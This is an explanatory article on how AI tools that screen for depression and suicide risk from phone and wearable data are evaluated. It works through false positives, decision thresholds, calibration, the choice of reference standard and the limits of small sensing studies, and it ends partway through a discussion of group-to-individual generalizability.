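# Assurance of AI screening for depression and suicide risk from behavioural signals: false positives, thresholds and clinical validation

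## How behavioural screening works and how its accuracy is measured

Behavioural screening for depression and suicide risk uses software to identify people who may be unwell from data about their daily behaviour, such as where their phone goes, how they sleep and move, how often they call anyone and how their voice sounds. Researchers call the collection step passive sensing, because a phone or wearable gathers behavioural or physiological data without asking the person to report anything. A machine-learning model turns the data into a score, and a high enough score produces a flag, the tool's output that a person may be depressed or at risk. The research is young and the studies are small. In *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies and found a median of about 60 participants. Related suicide models use health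 records such as diagnoses and past visits.

Assurance here means evidence that a tool is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. How reliable it must be depends on that use. A score good enough to prompt a nurse to ask a few more questions may be far too unreliable to justify sending police to someone's home. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn against concluding from good accuracy statistics alone that doctors can use a model. Most such statistics don't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

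These tools are appealing partly because few primary care visits include depression screening. In the United States, the share was 9.1% in 2019, against a target of 13.5%, according to *Increase the proportion of primary care visits*, a page from ODPHP, the federal office that sets national health targets. *Improving Depression Management in Primary Care* gives a much higher 2024 figure of 73.7% for federally qualified health centers, but on a separate measure that covers screening and follow-up. Interviews and questionnaires also happen at fixed moments and rely on memory. *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* notes that primary care often lacks the time and trained staff for a structured interview.

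Some people also hide what they feel. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, followed up adults who had answered phone surveys about suicidal thoughts three times a day for a month. Of the 81 who remembered having such thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had concealed or downplayed them, most commonly to avoid a call from the research team. If a flag from passive sensing leads to the same call, people who dread it can leave their phones at home, so passive sensing may not solve this problem as well as it seems to.

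*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. Some may have hidden such thoughts, but follow-up in the cohort studies averaged nine years, so others may not have had any when they were asked.

### From signal to flag

*Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts* (Auerbach, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) followed 186 high-risk adolescents for six months. An app on each adolescent's own phone recorded its GPS position. Software located the adolescent's home by finding where the phone spent most time between 2 and 6 a.m., and counted anywhere within 200 metres of that place as home. Each day was summarised as three numbers: time at home, distance travelled, and entropy, which is high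 when a person divides their time evenly among several places and low when they spend nearly all of it in one. The researchers averaged these numbers over each week, excluding weeks with fewer than three days of data. They then compared each week with the adolescent's own average, so the model's input is, for example, how much more or less time than usual the adolescent spent at home.

Other signals go through the same kind of reduction. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, give an unusually full account of it:

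- A wrist accelerometer, which measures movement, yields the intensity of a patient's activity, how broken up it is and how regular its daily rhythm.
- An optical heart sensor yields heart rate variability (the variation in timing between beats), and from the beat timings the software also estimates hours of sleep.
- Phone logs yield time spent on calls, the number of calls, different contacts and missed calls, and time in social apps.
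- Voice recordings yield loudness, steadiness and timbre, with the words themselves left out.

The data came to 130 numbers per patient per day. The voice recordings were 30 to 60 second answers to prompts, so collecting them was not strictly passive sensing.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, separate four layers: the sensor, the low-level feature (hours at home), the behavioural marker that researchers infer from it (social withdrawal) and the outcome (suicidal thoughts or an attempt). The step from feature to marker is interpretation, and in five of the 14 studies they reviewed, Kim and colleagues had to name the marker themselves. Interpretations also vary between research teams. *Cross-Platform Availability of Smartphone Sensors for Depression Indication Systems* (2025) lists reviews that treat GPS as a proxy for mobility,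 sleep, daily rhythm and social activity. GPS also cannot show what a teenager does at home.

Next comes the model. A common and simple kind, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Researchers estimate the weights using data from people whose true state they already know from a reference standard, the measure they judge the tool against, such as a clinical interview, a questionnaire or a recorded suicide attempt. In the main model of Auerbach and colleagues, the weight on extra time at home was 0.69. If a teenager spent one standard deviation more time at home than usual in a week, the odds of a suicidal event in the following week were therefore multiplied by e^0.69, or about two, but the estimated probability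 stayed below 1%.

Many teams use more flexible models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) describes a newer approach, the foundation model. This is a large model that first learns general patterns from wearable data without diagnostic labels and then serves as the starting point for many separate health detection tasks.

The last step is to set the decision threshold, the score above which the tool flags a person. Changing this threshold does not affect who counts as a case, which is determined by a separate questionnaire cut-off. On the PHQ-9, a nine-question self-report depression scale scored from 0 to 27, the usual cut-off is 10.

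### Detecting, tracking and forecasting

Tools built from the same sensors do three different jobs, and evidence for one job says little about the others.

Detection means judging whether a person is depressed now. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* reports a typical result. Passive sensing alone reached an AUC of 0.71 for depression. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with depression scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The students' survey answers from the previous week did slightly better, at 0.74. Combining the two gave the best result, 0.80, but still required students to answer questions.

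Tracking measures whether a patient with an established diagnosis is getting better or worse. Schreynemackers and colleagues built a separate model for each of 11 adults with recurrent depression, using up to a year of data, to predict each evening's symptom rating on a 20-point scale. They compared the models with guessing the patient's own past average every day. The simpler type of model did better than this for eight of the 11 patients, by 0.05 to 1.23 points, and the smallest of these gains could hardly matter to a clinician. The team adopted this comparison after no patient's model met the accuracy threshold they had set in advance. The sensors carried some information about most of these patients, but the study does not show that a doctor could rely on it.

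Forecasting asks whether something will happen in a stated period, and suicide attempts are the hardest case. Auerbach and colleagues recorded 33 suicidal events among 20 of their 186 participants. Only eight were attempts; the rest were attempts that someone broke off, emergency visits and hospital admissions. Time at home identified the weeks before an event with an AUC of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78), and the lower end of that interval is no better than chance. No model could predict which participants would have an event. More time at home was associated with events but did not predict suicidal thoughts in the following week. Because the signal did not carry over from events to thoughts even within one group of teenagers, nobody should assume that a depression detector will forecast attempts.

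Headline accuracy figures can easily obscure what a study predicted. In the studies reviewed by Kim and colleagues, AUCs for suicide-related outcomes ranged from 0.56 to 0.89. The 0.89 came from a study of 39 patients and 20 healthy volunteers in which "elevated risk" meant scoring at least one on a single item of a clinician's depression scale. A clinician's rating of depression severity was also among the main predictors, so the result doesn't show that wristband data alone can predict a suicide attempt.

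### Counting right and wrong flags

Any tool that gives a yes-or-no answer has four possible outcomes. Suppose a detection tool screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed according to the reference standard. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 70 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 750 |
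| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the screened population who have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. For a forecasting tool, it is the share who will have the outcome in the stated period.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags (70 of 100, or 70%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (720 of 900, or 80%). Both are calculated from people whose true condition is known, but a clinician looking at a flag does not know whether the person is depressed. The clinician needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are true cases. In this example it is 70 of 250, or 28%, and it would be lower if depression were rarer in the group. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are not cases (720 of 750, or 96%). Since 90% of the group were not depressed to begin with, the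 absence of a flag raises the probability that a person is not depressed only from 90% to 96%.

The positive likelihood ratio (LR+) is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a person is depressed. It equals sensitivity divided by (1 minus specificity), so here it is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. Before screening, the odds were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Among flagged people, they are 70 to 180, or 3.5 to 9.

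Many papers first report plain accuracy, the share of all people whom the tool classifies correctly. In the table, accuracy is 79% (790 of 1,000). A tool that never flagged anyone would score 90%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the further prevalence is from 50%, the easier it is to get high accuracy by giving everyone the same answer.

All these figures belong to one decision threshold. Moving it, with the same people and the same scores, gives a different set:

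| Decision threshold | Cases flagged (of 100) | Non-cases flagged (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 90 | 450 | 90% | 50% |
| Middle | 70 | 180 | 70% | 80% |
| High | 50 | 90 | 50% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle value identifies 20 more people who are depressed, but also flags 270 more who are not. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

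The AUC is the same in every row because its calculation does not use a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one case and one non-case, in which the case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The 100 cases and 900 non-cases form 90,000 pairs, so if the cases score higher in 72,000 of them, counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.80. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a clinic cannot work out from it how many false positives to expect.

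The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also does not reflect their size. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 and would stay the same if every estimate were divided by 100, though even a woman at extreme risk would then appear to have almost none.

Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, reveals this kind of error. In the invented example, suppose the model gave the 250 flagged people an average risk of 50%. It would have predicted 125 cases among them, but there were only 70. The predicted risks would be far too high even if the model ranked people very well. The ovarian model underestimated risk, and 23% more cancers occurred than it predicted. Averages can hide errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high at the top of the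 scale and too low at the bottom. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend plotting predicted against observed risk across the whole range. The plot matters most near the decision threshold. If only 3% of people scored at 10% turn out to be cases, a clinic that flags everyone above 10% will flag some people whose actual risk is far lower.

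## Stating what the tool is supposed to detect

Assurance starts with a written claim, because nobody can test a tool that is only supposed to "detect depression". A testable claim names the condition, the population, the time window, the reference standard and the action that a flag triggers. An invented example:

> Among adults registered with a primary care practice who agree to share phone data, the tool flags those who would meet the criteria for major depression in a clinical interview within the next two weeks. A nurse phones each flagged person within three working days.

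This claim limits which evidence can support it. Good results with college students don't support it, because it is about primary care patients. Neither does evidence that the tool recognises people who were depressed at some point in the past year. If the developer compared the tool only with a questionnaire, its accuracy against an interview is still unknown. Reviewers can use the nurse's call to estimate the burden of a false positive.

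Without a written claim about what the tool detects, a developer can look at the results and then pick the questionnaire, cut-off or time window that gave the best figure. A loose target can also mix conditions. In *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*, Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) tracked the location and app use of 217 Dutch adults and divided them into symptomatic and asymptomatic groups. People counted as symptomatic if they had had any of several depressive or anxiety disorders in the past six months, or scored above 13 on a depression questionnaire or above 9 on an anxiety questionnaire. Someone who recovered from panic disorder four months ago and someone who is severely depressed today would therefore both count as symptomatic.

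The models that used phone data reached a median AUC of 0.60, against 0.51 for models that used only demographic data. Aalbers and colleagues chose the broad target as a first exploration and reported that the phone data discriminated poorly. If the AUC had been 0.85, a less careful developer could have advertised the tool as a depression detector even if it mostly recognised anxiety.

### Questionnaire or interview

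The main choice of reference standard for depression is between a self-report questionnaire and a diagnostic interview. Questionnaires are cheap, and participants can fill one in on their phones every week. Interviews take time and trained people, and can be semi-structured or fully structured. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, describe a semi-structured interview as close to a guided conversation, in which a clinician asks standard questions but can add others and use judgement. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer, who need not be a clinician, reads every question word for word and adds nothing. Fully structured interviews may give more consistent results, but they may also be worse at identifying major depression.

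The choice of reference interview changes how accurate the PHQ-9 appears. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (2021) pooled studies that compared the questionnaire with different interviews. The questionnaire's sensitivity was a median of 21 percentage points higher against semi-structured interviews than against fully structured ones, and 11 points higher than against the MINI, a brief structured interview. Specificity hardly differed. At the usual cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 85% (95% confidence interval 79% to 89%) and a specificity of 85% (82% to 87%) against semi-structured interviews, according to figures from the same analysis reported in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*.

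These are good figures for nine questions, but the PHQ-9's errors matter when it is used to judge another tool. Suppose a phone tool flags 90% of people who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Suppose also that 2,000 people use it and that 200 of them (10%) would receive a diagnosis of major depression in a semi-structured interview. The 10% and the tool's two 90% figures are invented, and the PHQ-9 figures are the published ones.

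| PHQ-9 score | Interview result | People | Flagged by the tool |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10 or more | Depressed | 170 | 153 |
| 10 or more | Not depressed | 270 | 243 |
| Below 10 | Depressed | 30 | 3 |
| Below 10 | Not depressed | 1,530 | 153 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 552 |

The tool flags 156 of the 200 people with depression, so its sensitivity against the interview is 78%. It also flags 396 of the 1,800 people without depression, so its specificity is 78% too. Its PPV falls much further, from 72% when the target is a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more to 28% when the target is depression according to the interview (156 of the 552 people flagged). Even a tool that reproduced the PHQ-9 result perfectly would have a PPV of only 39% against the interview (170 of 440).

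The last column depends on the independence assumption that, among people with the same PHQ-9 result, the tool is equally likely to flag those who are depressed and those who are not. Real tools may break it in either direction. Arthritis can raise the PHQ-9 score by disturbing sleep and causing tiredness, and it also limits movement, so a tool based on movement could repeat the questionnaire's mistakes. A tool could also pick up depressed people who play down their symptoms on the form, which would make it better than the calculation suggests.

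With the same 552 flags and the same agreement with the PHQ-9, the tool's sensitivity against the interview could be anywhere from 63% to 100%. The other ranges are narrow, with specificity between 76% and 80% and PPV no higher than 36%. A study that compares the tool only with the PHQ-9 cannot show where the tool falls in these ranges.

The PHQ-9's accuracy also varies from place to place. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* reports that, among primary care patients in Botswana, a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity of 68.6% and a specificity of 79.6% against the MINI. With those figures and the same independence assumption, the invented tool's sensitivity would drop to about 65% and its specificity to about 74%.

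The best cut-off varies as well. It was 9 in Botswana. *Validation of screening tools for common mental health disorders* reports that a cut-off of 5 had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 91.9% among methadone patients in Hanoi. A pooled analysis cited in *Optimal cut-offs of depression screening tools during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that 8 was best when fully structured interviews were the reference standard. A claim that mentions "PHQ-9 depression" should therefore include the cut-off and the evidence for using it in the population being screened.

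### PocketPPD: a questionnaire target in new mothers

In *PocketPPD*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the risk of postpartum depression using only a smartphone. They recruited 61 mothers in Japan through a crowdsourcing site. All had iPhones and a first baby no more than a year old. For four weeks an app recorded location, steps, movement, calls and screen use. Each week the mothers also completed the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a self-report questionnaire, which gave 227 scores. Tang and colleagues counted the 60 weeks with a score of 9 or more as at risk, using the cut-off that earlier research had validated for Japan.

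The team reduced 364 features to 17 and tried four kinds of model, testing each on groups of five mothers whose data had not been used to train it. XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before it, performed best. With passive sensing alone, it reached an AUC of 0.754 and a sensitivity of 0.787. Its specificity was 0.440, so it flagged more than half of the weeks in which the mother was below the cut-off. Roughly a third of flagged weeks were at risk, compared with 26% of all weeks.

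Adding a morning survey on mood and sleep, along with background facts such as income and employment, raised the AUC to 0.832. The survey took about 30 seconds and reached 0.748 by itself, almost the same as continuous sensing. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that all of these figures are probably too high, because they chose the features using data from all 61 mothers, including those they later tested the models on.

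When the researchers repeated the analysis with a questionnaire cut-off of 13, which is common internationally, the number of at-risk weeks fell from 60 to 32, although the mothers and their phone data were the same.

| Sensing-only model | Cut-off 9 | Cut-off 13 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At-risk weeks (of 227) | 60 | 32 |
| AUC | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Sensitivity | 0.787 | 0.617 |
| Specificity | 0.440 | 0.643 |

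In PocketPPD the Edinburgh scale defines the cases, so a higher cut-off changes which weeks count as cases. Tang and colleagues describe the fall in sensitivity and the rise in specificity as the familiar trade-off, and they point out that the scale shows the same pattern against diagnostic interviews. That comparison is mistaken, because a higher cut-off in those studies makes the test stricter without changing the cases.

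Sensitivity fell because the model for the new cut-off flagged far fewer weeks, roughly 90 instead of 140. If the tool had kept flagging the same weeks, sensitivity would probably have risen, because the remaining cases were the more severe ones. The nearly unchanged AUC is better evidence that the signal does not depend on one cut-off, but it is based on only 32 at-risk weeks, some of them from the same mothers.

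The study also shows why a claim has to name its population. Auerbach and colleagues treated extra time at home as a possible warning sign in teenagers, but Tang and colleagues warn that in new mothers, low mobility or irregular nights may reflect childcare rather than withdrawal. In their data, the usual measures of how widely a person moves around were not useful enough to keep.

Other signals did better, and some depended on the mother's circumstances. Mothers whose morning step counts varied more had higher depression scores, as did those who made more of their evening journeys by car or other vehicle. Walking around late at night was more strongly associated with high scores among mothers without a job. A regular daily rhythm was more strongly associated with low scores as the baby got older. Tang and colleagues suggest that the evening journeys were errands, medical visits or attempts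 to get away for a while, but the phone data can't confirm that. With so many features and only 61 women, some of these associations may be due to chance, and they present them as hypotheses.

About 83% of the variation in depression scores was between mothers, and the rest was week-to-week variation within the same mother. For mothers whose scores were high on average but changed a lot, no version of the model could tell high weeks from low ones (AUCs of 0.26 to 0.48). The results therefore don't support a claim that the model can track changes in a mother's depression from week to week.

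The results don't support a claim to detect diagnosed postpartum depression either, because the study had no clinical diagnoses to compare with. At most, they show that passive sensing carries some information about whether a first-time mother in Japan with an iPhone will score 9 or more. Tang and colleagues prefer the lower cut-off because they consider missing a mother at risk worse than making an unnecessary referral. That may be right, but they don't specify who would receive a flag or when, so nobody can yet work out how much harm either error would do.

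### Suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths

"Suicide risk" is defined even more loosely than depression. Suicidal ideation, or thinking about suicide, ranges from a passive sense that life isn't worth living to active thoughts of killing oneself. Some people go on to make plans. An attempt is an act, and most people who make one survive. Researchers have used "suicide risk" for all of these and for scores that combine them.

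A tool that detects suicidal thoughts may be useless for predicting attempts, partly because thoughts are much more common. *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing* (Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues, 2025) followed 79 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or shown suicidal behaviour. For 28 days, their phones took a screenshot every five seconds during use, and they received six short surveys a day about suicidal thoughts and plans. Participants reported active ideation in 33% of the surveys they answered and planning in 13%. None reported an attempt during the study. A perfect detector of active ideation would therefore have raised a flag at a third of the answered surveys, with no reported attempt following during the study.

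Suicidal ideation and planning can also have different signals. Ammerman and colleagues searched the screenshots for words from a crisis-line dictionary. When people had more sleep-related words than usual on their screens, such as "nightmares", they reported more severe planning, but these words had no significant association with ideation. Words for suicide methods were associated with the absence of active ideation, possibly because words like "bridge" usually have nothing to do with suicide. The correlations with ideation were tiny, at 0.05 to 0.07, and the researchers reported no prediction accuracy.

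Kim and colleagues' review includes a study in which Ortiz and colleagues used a sensor shirt to measure breathing in 53 adults. Faster breathing was associated with past suicide attempts but not with current suicidal thoughts. Auerbach and colleagues found a similar difference for time spent at home.

The reference standards also differ. For ideation, the standard is almost always what the person is willing to say. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Use of ecological momentary assessment via wearable devices*, suggest that a wristband could help with psychiatric inpatients who deny suicidal thoughts. But they trained and tested their model on patients' answers in a clinical interview. If the model flagged a patient who had hidden such thoughts in the interview, the flag would count as a false positive. A study like this can show only how well a tool predicts what patients disclose.

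### What sensor studies have predicted

None of the 14 sensor studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed had death as an outcome. Nine measured suicidal thoughts, plans or a score on a risk scale. Three looked at past attempts, in samples of 26 to 53 people. Only two tried to forecast events, and both combined attempts with emergency visits or admissions. One was by Auerbach and colleagues. In the other, Barrigon and colleagues followed 225 psychiatric outpatients in Spain for six months and looked for sudden changes in walking, time at home and app use.

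Combining events gives researchers more cases, but it changes what the tool predicts. People may go to an emergency department to get help before an attempt. A model that predicts such visits may partly be predicting who seeks help, and it could miss people who attempt suicide without telling anyone.

Lee and colleagues studied 69 patients on a closed ward in South Korea. Their paper's title refers to "acute suicide risk", but they counted a patient as high risk if the patient reported any suicidal thought or wish. Of 151 assessments, 38 were positive, from 22 patients. Sleep and movement data from a wristband identified 29% of the positive assessments, the same share as a model that used age, sex, length of stay and the suicide-risk score from admission. Combining the two raised sensitivity to 56%, but the interval ran from 14% to 88%. The comparison also favoured the wristband, because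 its data ended on the morning of the assessment, while the admission score could be weeks old.

In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the screenshots that Ammerman and colleagues had collected. They used models that interpret both images and text to predict whether a person would report active suicidal thoughts in the next survey. When the models were trained on a person's earlier data, they predicted that person's later answers with an AUC of 0.83. For people not in the training data, the AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. A simple word search reached 0.62. The results could support a claim about monitoring a known patient after a period of calibration, but not about screening new patients. If the developer didn't specify the population, a reader could easily take the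 0.83 as evidence for both.

| Study | People | Outcome | Number of cases | Accuracy of sensing alone |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Czyz and colleagues | 102 | Ideation the next day | Not given by Kim and colleagues | AUC 0.56 |
| Jacobucci and colleagues | 70 | Active ideation at the next survey | 381 of 1,123 test surveys (same people, later) | AUC 0.83 for known people, about 0.50 for new ones |
| Lee and colleagues | 69 | Any suicidal thought or wish | 38 of 151 assessments | Sensitivity 29% |
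| Barrigon and colleagues | 225 | Attempt or psychiatric emergency visit within a week | Not given by Kim and colleagues | AUC 0.78 |
| Auerbach and colleagues | 186 | Attempt, emergency visit or admission in the next week | 33 events, 8 of them attempts | AUC 0.64 |

The first row comes from young adults recruited in an emergency department, who wore a wristband and answered daily surveys. The surveys alone predicted the next day's suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.84, and adding the wristband data did not improve on that. Horwitz and colleagues similarly found that sleep and step data did not improve predictions of suicidal thoughts among 2,881 medical interns. So far, asking people directly has worked better than using wearable data, at least for those willing to answer.

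*The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* (Melia, Musacchio Schafer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies, with 4,398 participants, that applied machine learning to data collected repeatedly in the moment, mostly through short surveys on a phone. Most of the studies predicted suicidal ideation, and none predicted death.

One study did predict suicide attempts. Wang and colleagues (2021) surveyed psychiatric inpatients repeatedly during their stay and predicted who would attempt suicide after discharge. Information from the start of the stay gave an AUC of 0.71, the average level of suicidal thinking gave 0.81, and how much those thoughts fluctuated gave 0.89. Adding the share of surveys a patient left unanswered raised the AUC to 0.93. This is evidence that attempts can be predicted, but it relies on what patients reported, so it does not show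 that passive sensing could do the same. Melia and colleagues also don't give the number of attempts, and a high AUC based on only a handful could easily be due to chance.

Small numbers also limit every sensor study of suicide attempts. Auerbach and colleagues recorded eight attempts among 186 teenagers, so catching or missing one would change sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. Deaths are far rarer, at more than 700,000 a year worldwide, or about 9 per 100,000 people, according to Kim and colleagues. Even if the 186 teenagers had been at a hundred times that risk, fewer than one death would have been expected in six months. Neither review includes a sensor study that predicted attempts as a separate outcome, or deaths at all, so accuracy figures for those outcomes have to come from elsewhere, chiefly from health-record models, which cover far more people.

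## Checking whether a group difference says anything about one person

Most of the evidence for passive sensing comes from comparing groups. Researchers measure a signal, such as daily movement, in people with and without depression and find that the averages differ. That difference can be reliable and still be of little use in judging whether one person is depressed, because people within each group also differ from one another. Some depressed people, for example, walk to work every day and move more than many people who aren't depressed.

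Lee, Kang and Lee (2026), in *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, collected 132 studies with 57,852 participants, covering sleep, activity, heart rate, phone use, speech and location. Gaps and differences in reporting ruled out pooling most of them, so the combined figures come from 22 studies with 6,947 participants. Six of the 11 pooled measures give the general picture:

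| Signal | Studies | Average in depressed people, compared with others | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Time to fall asleep | 5 | 4.75 minutes longer | 2.46 to 7.04 longer | 0.01 to 10.27 longer |
| Time in bed | 3 | 31.8 minutes longer | 18.2 to 45.4 longer | 2.3 to 55.2 longer |
| Activity counts | 5 | 0.71 SD lower | 0.09 to 1.33 lower | 2.18 lower to 0.71 higher |
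| Total sleep time | 8 | 2.65 minutes shorter | 15.8 shorter to 10.5 longer | 35.1 shorter to 29.6 longer |
| Daily steps | 3 | 0.58 SD lower | 2.40 lower to 1.23 higher | 4.46 lower to 3.04 higher |
| Mean heart rate | 5 | 2.8 beats per minute higher | 2.6 lower to 8.2 higher | 7.5 lower to 13.1 higher |

Activity counts are a wearable's tally of how much and how hard a person moves. Devices calculate them in different ways, so the difference between groups is in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people within a group vary.

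Only the first three differences were statistically significant. The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average effect. The prediction interval is wider because it estimates where the effect would fall in a new setting, with its own patients and devices. Depressed people are probably less active on average, but in a new clinic they could be much less active than other patients, or even more active. With only five studies, the prediction interval is a rough estimate.

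Lee, Kang and Lee rated the certainty of the activity result as low under GRADE, a standard scheme for grading evidence. Even that rating may be too high, because they marked down total sleep time partly for its wide prediction interval but did not mark down activity counts for inconsistency, although the prediction interval for activity counts includes effects in the opposite direction.

### From an average difference to one person's flag

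Suppose a tool flags people only for low activity. Its score is measured in standard deviations, and a higher score means less movement. If the scores of people with and without depression follow bell curves with the same spread, those without depression average 0 and those with it average d, the standardised difference between the two averages, which is 0.71 here.

To get the AUC, pick one depressed person and one person without depression at random. On average their scores differ by d. Both people vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the depressed person scores higher is therefore:

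AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.71 the AUC is Φ(0.50), or about 0.69.

For a specificity of 90%, the decision threshold has to sit at z = 1.28, because 90% of a standard bell curve lies below that point. The share of depressed people above it is:

Sensitivity = Φ(d − z)

This gives a sensitivity of Φ(0.71 − 1.28) = Φ(−0.57), or about 28%. The tool would flag 28 of 100 people with depression and 10 of 100 people without it. About a quarter of the people with depression would be more active than the average person without it.

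The same formulas show how much the uncertainty in the meta-analysis matters:

| Size of the activity difference | d | AUC | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction interval, unfavourable end | −0.71 | 0.31 | 2% |
| Confidence interval, lower end | 0.09 | 0.53 | 12% |
| Pooled estimate | 0.71 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Confidence interval, upper end | 1.33 | 0.83 | 52% |
| Prediction interval, favourable end | 2.18 | 0.94 | 82% |

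In the worst of these settings the tool would flag a smaller share of depressed people than of everyone else.

A bigger study would narrow the confidence intervals but would not reduce the overlap between the two groups. With 2,000 people in each group, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would have a p-value of about 0.002, but the AUC would be only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. To flag 80% of depressed people at 90% specificity, a single feature would need to differ between the groups by about 2.1 standard deviations, three times the pooled figure for activity.

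The bell curves are a simplification, and assuming equal spread can hide useful information. Lee, Kang and Lee suggest that total sleep time showed no average difference because some depressed people sleep too little and others too much. Suppose both groups average the same amount of sleep, but the spread is one and a half times as wide among depressed people. The formula gives an AUC of 0.50, but a tool that flagged both unusually short and unusually long sleep would catch 27% of depressed people at 90% specificity, almost as many as the activity tool.

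Other departures from the model are likely to make screening less accurate. Many of the studies recruited depressed people and a comparison group separately. A clinic's patients also include people with mild symptoms, chronic pain or a broken leg, whose activity may look much like that of someone with depression.

### What more features can add

Few tools rely on one feature, and combining several does help. If the features are unrelated to each other within each group, the combined difference is √(d₁² + d₂² + …). If k features each have the same d and every pair has a correlation of r, it is:

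Combined d = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

For features as good as activity counts, this gives:

| Number of features | Correlation between them | Combined d | AUC | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | – | 0.71 | 0.69 | 28% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 39% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 35% |

Sensor features tend to be correlated, because someone who stays at home also takes fewer steps and visits fewer places. If the correlation between features is 0.5, combining even an unlimited number of them would only match two uncorrelated features, with an AUC of 0.76. These figures are also best cases, because they assume that the developer knows the ideal weight for every feature. In a study with 60 participants, the developer has to estimate the weights and will get some of them wrong.

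*Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* examines how much combining features helps predict depression severity among 107 German adults with Android phones. Screen time alone correlated at 0.37 with depression scores on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts), so it explained about 14% of the variation between people. The best combination of sensing features explained 20%. Short mood surveys explained 35%, and surveys and sensing together explained 45%.

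Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error only slightly. The sensing features would reduce it from 4.4 points, the standard deviation of scores in the sample, to about 4.0, and adding the surveys would reduce it to about 3.3. The errors may be larger for new people, because the researchers chose the features and measured the fit on the same participants.

Combining features also works less well if depression changes different behaviours in different people. Lampe, Collins and colleagues (2026), in a study summarised by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, tracked 297 people with depression for 90 days and found two or three profiles in their sensor data. Some participants slept less, woke more at night and had less social contact, but one large group had moderate, fairly stable levels on every measure. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether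 that group's data would look any different from healthy people's. If not, a passive sensing tool would miss many of them however many features it used.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

Everything so far concerns differences between people, but a tool that tracks a patient has to detect changes within that patient. A signal that distinguishes depressed people from well people may not show when one person becomes depressed. Suppose a retired woman spends 20 hours a day at home when she is well, while a courier spends 11 hours at home when he is well and 15 when he is depressed. A tool that flags anyone above 16 hours would flag her every day even though she is well, and would miss his depression.

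*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives an example of a relationship that holds across a group but reverses within each person. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more experienced, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the group data that a person can avoid typos by speeding up.

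To see how often this kind of mismatch occurs, they took repeated measurements from six earlier studies and arranged them in a grid, with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. Correlations across a row show how two measures vary together among people at one moment, while correlations down a column show how they vary together in one person over time.

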